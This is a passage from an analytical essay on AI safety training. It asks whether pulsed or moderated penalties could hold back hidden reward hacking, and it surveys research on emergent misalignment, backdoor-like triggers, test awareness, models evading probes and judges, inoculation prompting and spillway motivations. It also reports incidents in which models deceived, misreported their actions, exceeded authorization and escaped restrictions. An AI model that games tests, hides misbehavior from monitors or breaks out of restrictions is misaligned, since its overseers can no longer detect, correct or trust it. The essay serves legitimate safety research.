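Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled chats. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehavior disappeared from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

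This supports the fourth premise, since standard safety training left much of the problem in place. But it counts against the second premise, because learning to hack rewards produced other misbehavior in this experiment rather than holding it back. A developer who tolerated visible hacking to suppress something worse might well have ended up with more of both.

### How much remains behind a trigger

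Dubiński and colleagues used smaller experiments, in which they knew exactly what the bad training data contained, to study how such leftovers arise. They tested changed training instructions and two common remedies: diluting the bad data with good data and training on good data afterwards.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that included fish contained poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions unrelated to cooking, but it sometimes gave them when the researchers added a mention of the sea. Asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for a road trip.

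They also mixed ordinary helpful conversations with examples of insecure code. Training on insecure code alone makes a model misbehave on many unrelated subjects. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. The rate was 25% when it was told to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles a programming task.

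Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixed training. The researchers first trained GPT-4o entirely on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. With the programming format, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the format. The original model gave none. Some misbehavior therefore remained, and a standard test would probably miss it. But the rate was far below the 25% from mixed training, so the later training had probably removed most of the triggered misbehavior along with the visible kind.

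Competitive release would instead predict that hidden misbehavior spreads as training removes the visible kind. The closest results to this came from individual questions. For instance, when the researchers used the programming format to ask the model to name one wish, misaligned answers were more common when a moderate share of the training data was insecure code than when the share was higher. More good data could therefore make the triggered misbehavior worse on that question, but the average rate of misaligned answers across all eight questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code.

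It is unclear why training on 10,000 conversations worked so well here when Anthropic's safety training left so much misbehavior in place. Perhaps the tests here were closer to the training. Answering an oddly formatted question is much more like a chat than editing files for an hour as an agent is. If so, developers could remove more misbehavior by training on a wider range of situations, and would not need to train more gently.

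### Anti-scheming training and awareness of tests

Apollo Research and OpenAI tried a more direct approach in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, that is, deliberately withheld or distorted important information. The tests covered more than 180 simulated situations, most of them quite different from the training.

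In unfamiliar situations, covert actions fell after training from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This roughly thirtyfold reduction suggests that the training changed something more general than the models' responses to particular prompts. But further searching still turned up misbehavior, so the training had not eliminated it.

The models also often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and did so more after the training. The model misbehaved less when Schoen and colleagues altered its reasoning so that it took the situation for a test, and more when they removed signs of that belief.

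A hypothetical model that recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but takes covert actions 4% of the time when it doesn't recognize a test, would score 0.4% overall. Its rate in actual use could be ten times that. This would still be well below 13%, so awareness of testing doesn't necessarily mean that the training failed. But nobody can read the remaining rate directly from the test results, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep misbehavior below a chosen level.

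### Training methods found by automated researchers

The most encouraging evidence for elimination comes from an Anthropic fellowship project of August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten known problems, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one GPU, and each search lasted up to 48 hours.

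The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed, combined over three to five tests of the same problem. A method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further test for each problem was hidden from them entirely.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also generally did better in open-ended conversations where another AI invented new ways to provoke the behavior. Anthropic reports that the best result for deception closed 85% of the gap.

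These results count against the idea that training only fixes what developers test for, because something the agents' tests had not measured also improved. The improvement did not generalize when the agents optimized a single test instead of several. This fits the reasoning behind combining drugs, since a model can more easily find a peculiar way to satisfy one test than four different ones.

"Mitigate" is the right word for what they achieved. Even closing 85% of the gap leaves some of it, and in two sycophancy comparisons the full system closed only 23% and 29%. As a side effect, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the capability check was too coarse to reject them.

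Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to real development. They asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to fix all ten problems together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. With the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. A small amount of well-chosen data therefore brought it most of the way to the released model's score, but both models remained well short of 100%.

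All ten problems already had established tests, so they correspond to detected misbehavior. Even the hidden questions tested for these known problems, such as deception. Chen and colleagues say the method is weak against unknown and rare failures, because the agents would have nothing to optimize. They also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

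### What repeated correction leaves behind

That last gap matters because developers keep correcting a model. They train it for new abilities, its behavior drifts, and they find problems and train it again. Redwood Research has argued that this repeated correction leaves behind whatever faults go undetected. The model looks better after each round, but a larger share of its remaining faults are ones that nobody can detect.

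Suppose each round of training introduces ten new faults and the developer finds and removes nine. After 20 rounds the model has 20 faults, all hidden from the developer's tests, which come back clean throughout. Without any correction, the model would have 200. The argument gives a good reason to distrust clean test results, but not by itself a reason to correct less.

It becomes one if correction creates hidden faults. If one of the nine corrected faults in each round were hidden rather than removed, the model would end up with 40 hidden faults instead of 20. The adversarial training of the sleeper agents and some of the experiments with detectors in the reward suggest how this could happen.

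The most promising reply is that correction also removes faults nobody has found. The hidden tests in Chen and colleagues' study support this, as does the fall in covert actions in unfamiliar situations. If each round of correction also removed a fifth of the undetected faults, their number would level off at four instead of growing forever. That would be containment in a sense, but it would come from correcting every fault that is found.

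Another reply is that a fault missed in one round may turn up in the next. A test that misses a given fault 10% of the time, at random, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it three times in a row. But repeating the test won't help if it never covers the situation in which the fault appears, as with the sleeper agents' triggers.

Nobody has measured these rates over many rounds of correction in a large model. The argument about drift is plausible, but without those measurements a developer can't use it to determine whether hidden faults are increasing, holding steady or declining.

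### Starting again or withholding the model

If safety training goes badly, a developer can discard the result and return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. Doing so removes any habit of evading a detector that the model has learned since then. A doctor can't undo a failed attempt at a cure this way, because the resistant cells remain in the patient's tumor.

The developer can also decide not to release the model. OpenAI did this on September 28, 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. It also went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than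 Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not publicly name.

The model had improved in another respect. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. Withholding the model avoided a bad compromise, but OpenAI could do this only because the faults showed up in tests. If the model had learned to behave well in those tests, OpenAI would have released it.

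The same limit applies to starting again. Suppose one course of safety training removes a kind of misbehavior 30% of the time, hides it from the developer's test 10% of the time, and visibly fails 60% of the time. The table shows what the developer ends up with under different policies.

| Policy | Removed | Hidden | Still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train once and release whatever results | 30% | 10% | 60% |
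| Return to the earlier checkpoint after each visible failure | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Keep training the failed model, with the chance of hiding now 30% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Return to the checkpoint, and add a test that catches half of what the first misses | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Starting again is much better than releasing a model that visibly misbehaves. It is also better than continuing to train the failed model if, as assumed here, that model has already learned part of what it needs to evade the test. But each restart has the same odds of removing or hiding the misbehavior, and the developer stops at the first model that passes, so the ratio of removed to hidden misbehavior stays at three to one however many times the developer tries.

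This changes how a developer should choose the training pressure. A milder method might remove the misbehavior only 10% of the time but hide it only 2% of the time. A single attempt would usually fail, but with restarts the method would end in real removal 83% of the time, compared with 75% for the harsher method. It would take about eight attempts on average instead of two or three. If the harsher method instead had the higher ratio of removal to hiding, the ability to restart would be a reason to use full pressure. We don't yet know from experiments which kind of training has the higher ratio in large models.

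Restarting is most useful when the developer finds what caused the failure and fixes it. Anthropic's model misbehaved widely because it had learned to cheat on particular programming tasks. A developer who discovered this could return to the checkpoint from before that training, repair the tasks and train again at full strength, with far less misbehavior that could end up hidden. Repeating the same training with new random seeds until a model passes the tests would only select a model that passes them, without fixing the cause.

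Developers can select this way without meaning to. Chen and colleagues' agents tried 1,601 methods, and a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same method to get a better score by chance. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Even in an honest search, the best of about 150 scored methods owes part of its score to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore chose their final methods using the hidden tests, then judged them on conversations they had not used to make the choice.

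Restoring a checkpoint also undoes only changes to the model, not its effects on the outside world. Mint reports that on September 20 an OpenAI research model (not GPT-6.1 Astra) that was supposed to be offline during training got around its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI could discard the run but could not take back the messages, and the breach of Hugging Face in July had victims outside the company. An attempt to eliminate misbehavior is easy to reverse only if the model can't do lasting harm before the developer learns that the attempt failed.

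## What moderated training would consist of

The Moffitt doctors could use a blood test to time the pauses in a patient's treatment. To pause the penalties in a training run, a developer would need to know how often the model misbehaves, including the cases the detector misses, and would have to tolerate some misbehavior in the meantime. The fifth premise depends on both being possible.

### The adaptive rule, written for training

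Carried over to training, the Moffitt rule would read:

1. Measure how often the model misbehaves, using a test that plays no part in training.
2. Penalize flagged attempts until that rate has halved.
3. Remove the penalty, but keep training the model on the task.
4. Restore the penalty when the rate is back to its starting value, and repeat from step 2.

A model that misbehaved in 40% of its attempts at the start would train with the penalty until the rate fell below 20%, then without it until the rate returned to 40%.

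Many models have no useful starting value, because they hardly misbehave before training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) introduces a set of programming tasks in which the model begins to cheat only during training. On such tasks, the developer would have to pick a ceiling on the cheating rate, say 10%, and start penalizing cheating when the model reaches it.

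The developer also has to promptly stop penalizing, since the Moffitt investigators blame most of their failures on overtreatment. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a similar lag in constrained PPO, a training method that automatically puts more weight on a limit when the model exceeds it. If the weight changes too slowly, it stays high long after the model is back within the limit. The lag should be easier to fix in training than in a clinic, because a developer can measure every few steps instead of once a month.

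The pause itself is harder to justify, because it helps only if hidden hacks become less common while the penalty is off. Suppose, as in the earlier toy calculation, that honest attempts earn 1 and open hacks earn 2 during a pause, and that hidden hacks earn 1.9 because hiding makes them slightly less reliable. Under the replicator equation, a behavior becomes more common only if it earns more than the average. While hidden hacks are rare, the average is 1 plus the share of open hacks, so hidden hacks decline only when the model hacks openly in more than 90% of its attempts. That threshold would be 50% if hiding removed half the gain from hacking, and hidden hacks would never decline if hiding didn't reduce the gain at all.

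In the Moffitt group's model of prostate cancer, resistant cells start to decline once sensitive cells fill a sixth of the available capacity. If an AI system had to cheat nine times out of ten for moderated training to have the same benefit, the tradeoff would be much worse.

### Penalties that already switch on and off

Developers already use penalties that respond to the rate of misbehavior, though for a different reason. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the penalty is

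*λ* × max(0, *C* − *d*)

where *C* is the average harmfulness of the model's responses, as scored by a second model, and *d* is the level the developer will accept. Below *d* there is no penalty at all. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) instead changes the weight of the penalty gradually, raising it while the model is over the limit and lowering it afterwards. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless. That trade is the usual reason for tolerating some misbehavior, and it has nothing to do with holding back hidden forms.

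Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a penalty of this kind with a fixed one in *IR³*. They started with a model that had learned to exploit its reward, estimated which features of its responses earned undeserved reward, and trained it again with a penalty on those features. One version kept the penalty constant, while the other adjusted it like a thermostat to keep hacking below a ceiling, typically 10% to 20% of the original level. In one test, the gap between the score the model had trained on and a separate ground-truth score fell from 1.86 before the repair to 0.41 with the constant penalty and 0.45 with the adjusted one.

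Allowing a little hacking therefore did almost no harm here, but it brought no visible benefit either. The ground-truth score would have reflected exploits that the penalty missed, so the thermostat should have scored higher if leniency had suppressed them. This is only weak evidence against the adaptive rule, because a thermostat can settle at a steady setting and never really pause.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to cycles of treatment. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the trained model's responses and looks for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a judge applies the whole list to every response. A penalty comes off the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it, and the system can write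 it again if the habit returns.

Baldo and colleagues tried this on counseling replies and short stories, and measured quality with outside benchmarks that played no part in training.

| | Reward model alone | With changing penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counseling, end of training | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, end of training | 54.8 | 60.5 |

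Without the penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories eventually contained the word "galactic". But this system lifts a penalty only when the habit seems to be gone, which is more like treating a patient until remission than containing a tumor. Also, the main comparison was with training that had no penalties, so it can't show whether lifting them helped.

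### An experiment that would test the schedule

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of constant and pulsed penalties that also counts hidden misbehavior. Wong and colleagues' programming tasks would suit such an experiment. The model is rewarded if its program passes the tests, and it can cheat by redefining the function that runs them. The code is public, and this kind of cheating can be detected automatically. To measure hidden misbehavior, someone would have to add another loophole that the detector can't catch.

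| Group | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Penalty on and off according to the adaptive rule | |
| Constant penalty with the same total | Whether pausing helps at all |
| Penalty on and off on a fixed timetable, with the same total | Whether pauses have to follow the model's behavior |
| Adaptive rule, with visible hacks left out of the training data during pauses | Whether visible hacks are what holds hidden ones back |

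The researchers would run the adaptive group first, add up the penalty weight over all its training steps, and give the same total to the groups with constant and scheduled penalties. They would then count both kinds of hack by checking the programs directly instead of using the detector. Leaving visible hacks out during pauses matters because hidden hacks might decline only because they are less reliable. If they decline just as fast without visible hacks, competition isn't causing the decline.

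Under the replicator equation, each behavior's final share depends only on the total reward it has earned over the run, so a penalty of 3 for half the run should produce the same mix as a penalty of 1.5 throughout. If the adaptive group ended with fewer hidden hacks than the constant group, something outside this simple model would have to be the cause. The difference would need to be large to be statistically significant, though. Wong and colleagues ran each of their setups ten times, and with ten runs per group, even 9 bad runs against 4 would narrowly fail the usual significance test.

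### Why the training detector can't time the pauses

PSA is an imperfect marker, but treatment doesn't train a tumor to produce less of it, whereas a penalty trains a model to set off fewer flags.

*hacktrace* (2026) contains an extreme example. When the penalty came from a simple text classifier, 46% of the training attempts that passed the tests late in training were cheats, compared with 1.5% when it came from a better detector. By then, given one cheating solution and one honest one, the classifier rated the cheat as more suspicious only 13% to 18% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who used this classifier to decide when to pause the penalty would have removed it while cheating was widespread.

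The obvious alternative, a second detector with no influence on the reward, may be fooled by whatever fools the first. Wong and colleagues trained a model against an AI judge and found that its cheats increasingly came with reassuring explanations. The share of cheating solutions with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and some printed "All tests passed!" The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the runs they examined, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have reduced the loss.

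Comparing two detectors can sometimes show how many hacks both miss. If each flags 80 hacks and 64 of these are the same, each has caught 64 of the other's 80. Each therefore seems to catch 80% of all hacks, which would make the total about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. But the method assumes that the detectors miss hacks independently. If there were another 200 hacks that neither detector could catch, the estimate would still be 100.

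Developers can catch some kinds of misbehavior without a detector. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can cheat only by editing a file, so comparing the files before and after catches every case. Developers could plant exploits like this among ordinary tasks and count how often the model uses them, though this would miss any exploits they didn't think to plant.

People could also audit a random sample of attempts. If they check 300 and find no misbehavior, the true rate is probably below 1%. But they would need to check about 2,300 attempts each time to tell reliably whether the rate has risen from 1% to 2%. Checking that many carefully enough to notice what the detector missed would cost much more than a blood test.

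Even a good independent measure loses some of its value once developers act on it, just as fixing the bugs a detector finds favors the hacks it misses. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns of the same effect when developers choose training methods based on a monitor's results. Using a measure only to time pauses in the penalty should do less damage, because no single attempt earns more reward by evading it. But misbehavior the measure misses would not bring the penalty back.

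The fifth premise is therefore reasonable for known exploits that a program can check for, but developers have no marker as good as PSA for misbehavior that nobody has anticipated.

### Smaller penalties and discarded attempts

Wong and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on how hard to penalize. They trained the same small model with penalties of half, equal to and twice the reward for a correct solution, and identified cheating independently of the detector. The light penalties failed to prevent cheating, and the model didn't need to evade the detector because cheating earned enough reward despite the occasional penalty.

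Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also led to more evasion when the detector was a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With the heaviest penalty, scaled to the probe's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs, because doing so let it change its activations in ways that lowered the penalty. This result is about as close as these experiments come to a maximum tolerated dose. It supports avoiding the most extreme penalties, but a very light penalty would mostly produce a model that cheats openly.

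The pattern of the detector's mistakes mattered more than its accuracy. Simulated detectors that made random errors and were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or outperformed real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which hacks were safe only if the detector missed them predictably.

A gentler option is to discard flagged attempts so that the model learns nothing from them. When a probe flagged the attempts, discarding them stopped the model from learning to disguise its activations, but the model still found hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Discarding made no difference when an AI judge did the flagging. So a developer can reduce one kind of evasion by treating flagged behavior less harshly, without rewarding it.

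### Stopping early, a larger β and off-policy data

In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, the counseling model trained on the reward alone peaked at a score of 3.69 and ended at 3.37, so stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline. But the model trained with changing penalties scored 3.80 at the end, so it gained from training that a cautious developer would have cut short. Finding the right moment to stop also required an outside benchmark.

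In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a larger *β* kept the rate of lying near zero even with a mediocre detector, but it restricts good changes along with bad ones. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, a KL penalty narrowed the gap between the training score and the true score from 1.86 to 1.42, far less than penalties aimed at particular features did. It also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 89.8% to 88.2%.

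Off-policy data led to less lying than on-policy training when recall was poor, but a model that learns only from fixed examples can't discover a better way of doing a task by trying it. That is acceptable for teaching a style of answering, but it is a serious limitation if the training is meant to make the model better at programming.

### Repairing the task

A developer can also remove the exploit so that there is nothing to penalize. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on one of its models, describes agents that were supposed to repair faulty software but instead found and copied the published fix. Xiaomi responded by preparing the training environments more carefully, searching them for exploits, and auditing the agents' attempts throughout training. It also trained the model on examples in which the model had cheated, reviewed the bad decision, and then continued honestly.

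Making the tasks easier can also help, even if the exploit remains. The model initially solved only 20% of Wong and colleagues' standard problems, and every run without a detector ended in cheating. On an easier set, of which it could solve 49%, only 60% of runs ended in cheating, and the cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay the cheating. This fits the earlier point that hacks spread most easily on tasks too hard to do honestly.

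In two other environments, Wong and colleagues used easier problems, set the detector to flag more attempts, and either used a stronger judge or discarded flagged attempts. A model giving medical advice then agreed with patients' wrong guesses no more often than one trained without an incentive to do so. In a biography-writing task, this approach eliminated the extra invented facts that the reward had encouraged when it used a judge, but it hardly helped with a probe, because the probe caught only about 30% of the fabrication that emerged during training.

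Repairing flaws mostly takes labor, and people can repair only the flaws they have found. Easier problems may also teach a capable model less. But repairs work whether or not visible and hidden hacks compete.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the exploit in place and tells the model, during training, that using it is allowed or even wanted. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) used training data that contained solutions written to pass particular tests without solving the problem. They added an instruction asking for code that works only on the test case provided. When they dropped the instruction after training, the model was less likely to write such code. They recommend choosing the instruction that best brings out the bad behavior from the model before training. They tested the method only on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates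 fixed examples.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the effect as a change in what the model associates with the bad behavior. The model learns to cheat when it gets a programming task if the instruction is absent, but with the instruction it learns to cheat when someone asks it to, which users don't normally do.

Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the model still learns the bad behavior. They trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. The models rarely showed wider misbehavior in ordinary use, but telling them "You are evil" brought it back fairly easily. Even a prompt about writing secure code brought out some of it. Dubiński and colleagues found similar triggers in GPT-4.1, and the same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure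 code.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reward hacking that had generalized to sabotage and other misbehavior. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports also describe using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper says the method only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

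Other results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning with inoculation still hacked between 23% and 45% of the time, depending on the test prompt, compared with about 50% for a model trained without any remedy and tested with its usual prompt. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation held the hacking rate below 20%, but penalties and removing hacks from the earlier training data did the same and preserved more of the model's ability to do the task. The penalties came from a detector that caught every hack. As the researchers increased the penalties, one model's hacking rate also fell on other programming tests, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another.

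Inoculation resembles adaptive therapy in that the developer leaves visible misbehavior alone during training, so the model gets no reward for hiding it. Open hacks may even crowd out hidden ones that earn no more reward.

A doctor using adaptive therapy needs the spared sensitive cells to stay in the patient and crowd out resistant ones. Inoculation isn't supposed to work that way, because the developer hopes that the permitted hacks will stop as soon as the permission is removed. A closer medical comparison would be a tumor confined to tissue that a surgeon is about to remove, though the triggers found by Tan and colleagues suggest that some of the trained behavior can remain after the permission is gone.

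### Steering reward-seeking into a harmless form

If flawed rewards will give a model some bad motivation anyway, developers might at least choose which one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a proposal to give the model a mild wish to score well on its current task, which developers can easily satisfy. It calls this a spillway motivation, after the channels that safely release excess water from a dam. During training, any cheating would come from this wish. In ordinary use, the developer would tell the model that it will get full marks whatever it does, so that its better motives guide its behavior.

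The proposal assumes that reward hacking comes from something like a wish for a high score. That assumption is at least plausible for current models. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* summarizes a post reporting that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to hack because it raises their score.

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* tests the idea on Llama 3.3 70B, using programming problems that each had one incorrect test, so an honest solution could not pass every test. The model could see the expected answers and copy them into its program. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on invented documents about an assistant with a spillway motivation, then on 200 examples of that assistant deciding to cheat because its wish for a high score was unsatisfied.

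| Training method | Hacking in later tests |
|---|---|
| Spillway motivation | about 10% |
| Spillway motivation without the 200 examples | about 100% |
| Best inoculation prompt that allowed hacking in general | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that described the exact hack | about 0% |

The comparison favors the spillway method, since the models with inoculation prompts got no extra training beforehand. The 200 examples also used the same kind of cheating as the later training, which a developer may not be able to predict. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the post pointed out that the model might simply have learned to cheat under one prompt and not under another, without gaining a new motivation. Using two prompts that differ by only a few words would help test this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also gives reason for caution, finding that training on invented documents doesn't prevent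 reward hacking from spreading to wider misbehavior.

The prompt that described the exact hack probably worked so well because the model was already hacking at a high rate when reinforcement learning began, so training had less to change. In that sense, inoculation may be a form of moderated training that works by reducing how much the model changes. But a developer who can describe the exact hack can usually fix the task instead, in this case by correcting one test.

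The spillway proposal comes closest of the methods here to the reasoning behind adaptive therapy. It relies on training reinforcing a harmless motivation when a hack succeeds, which leaves less reinforcement for a dangerous one. A controllable form of misbehavior then competes with a worse one, although the developer has to create the controllable form first. The experiment didn't test this competition, because it measured hacking and not whether a more dangerous motivation developed.

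Redwood Research acknowledges that the method could backfire. Drawing attention to reward might make models hack more often, or make them better at pursuing reward in new ways. The skills they learn might also depend on wanting a high score, and so weaken once developers satisfy that wish. Redwood Research also worries that inoculation could encourage scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to keep its own goals, because inoculation keeps the model aware that developers are trying to protect its values. To reduce reliance on inoculation, it suggests adding a smaller amount of training without the special prompt, on tasks whose scoring the developers trust.

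### What it costs to tolerate visible misbehavior

Open cheating in a sealed training environment harms nobody directly, but it wastes training, because a model that has found an exploit gains little reward from learning the task. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, models that encountered the exploit with no detector in place solved fewer problems honestly than models trained without the exploit. Environments are also not always sealed, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

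Tolerated behavior may also become harder to remove. Baldo and colleagues found that once the penalty began, bad habits that were still rare disappeared within a few training steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end. This may be partly because the reward favored the common habits more strongly. But it also fits the idea that a model learns most from what it does most often, and it suggests penalizing a habit as soon as it appears.

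Misbehavior can also spread, as it did in Anthropic's experiments. In Baldo and colleagues' story-writing runs, habits that the reward encouraged in the stories also appeared in the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. So if a developer left visible habits alone to keep the reasoning readable, those habits could damage the reasoning anyway.

Redwood Research argues that repeatedly training against the misbehavior developers notice favors models with more patient and ambitious aims, because such models have more reason to behave well under inspection. If that is right, visible misbehavior is a valuable warning. But a developer can keep the warning by recording the misbehavior and investigating its cause, without releasing a model that still misbehaves or continuing to reward the misbehavior.

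A developer using the adaptive rule would also have to decide when in the cycle to release the model. The model would be misbehaving at the highest rate the developer allows at the end of a pause. It would misbehave less often at the end of a penalty phase, but a larger share of its misbehavior would be the kind the detector misses.
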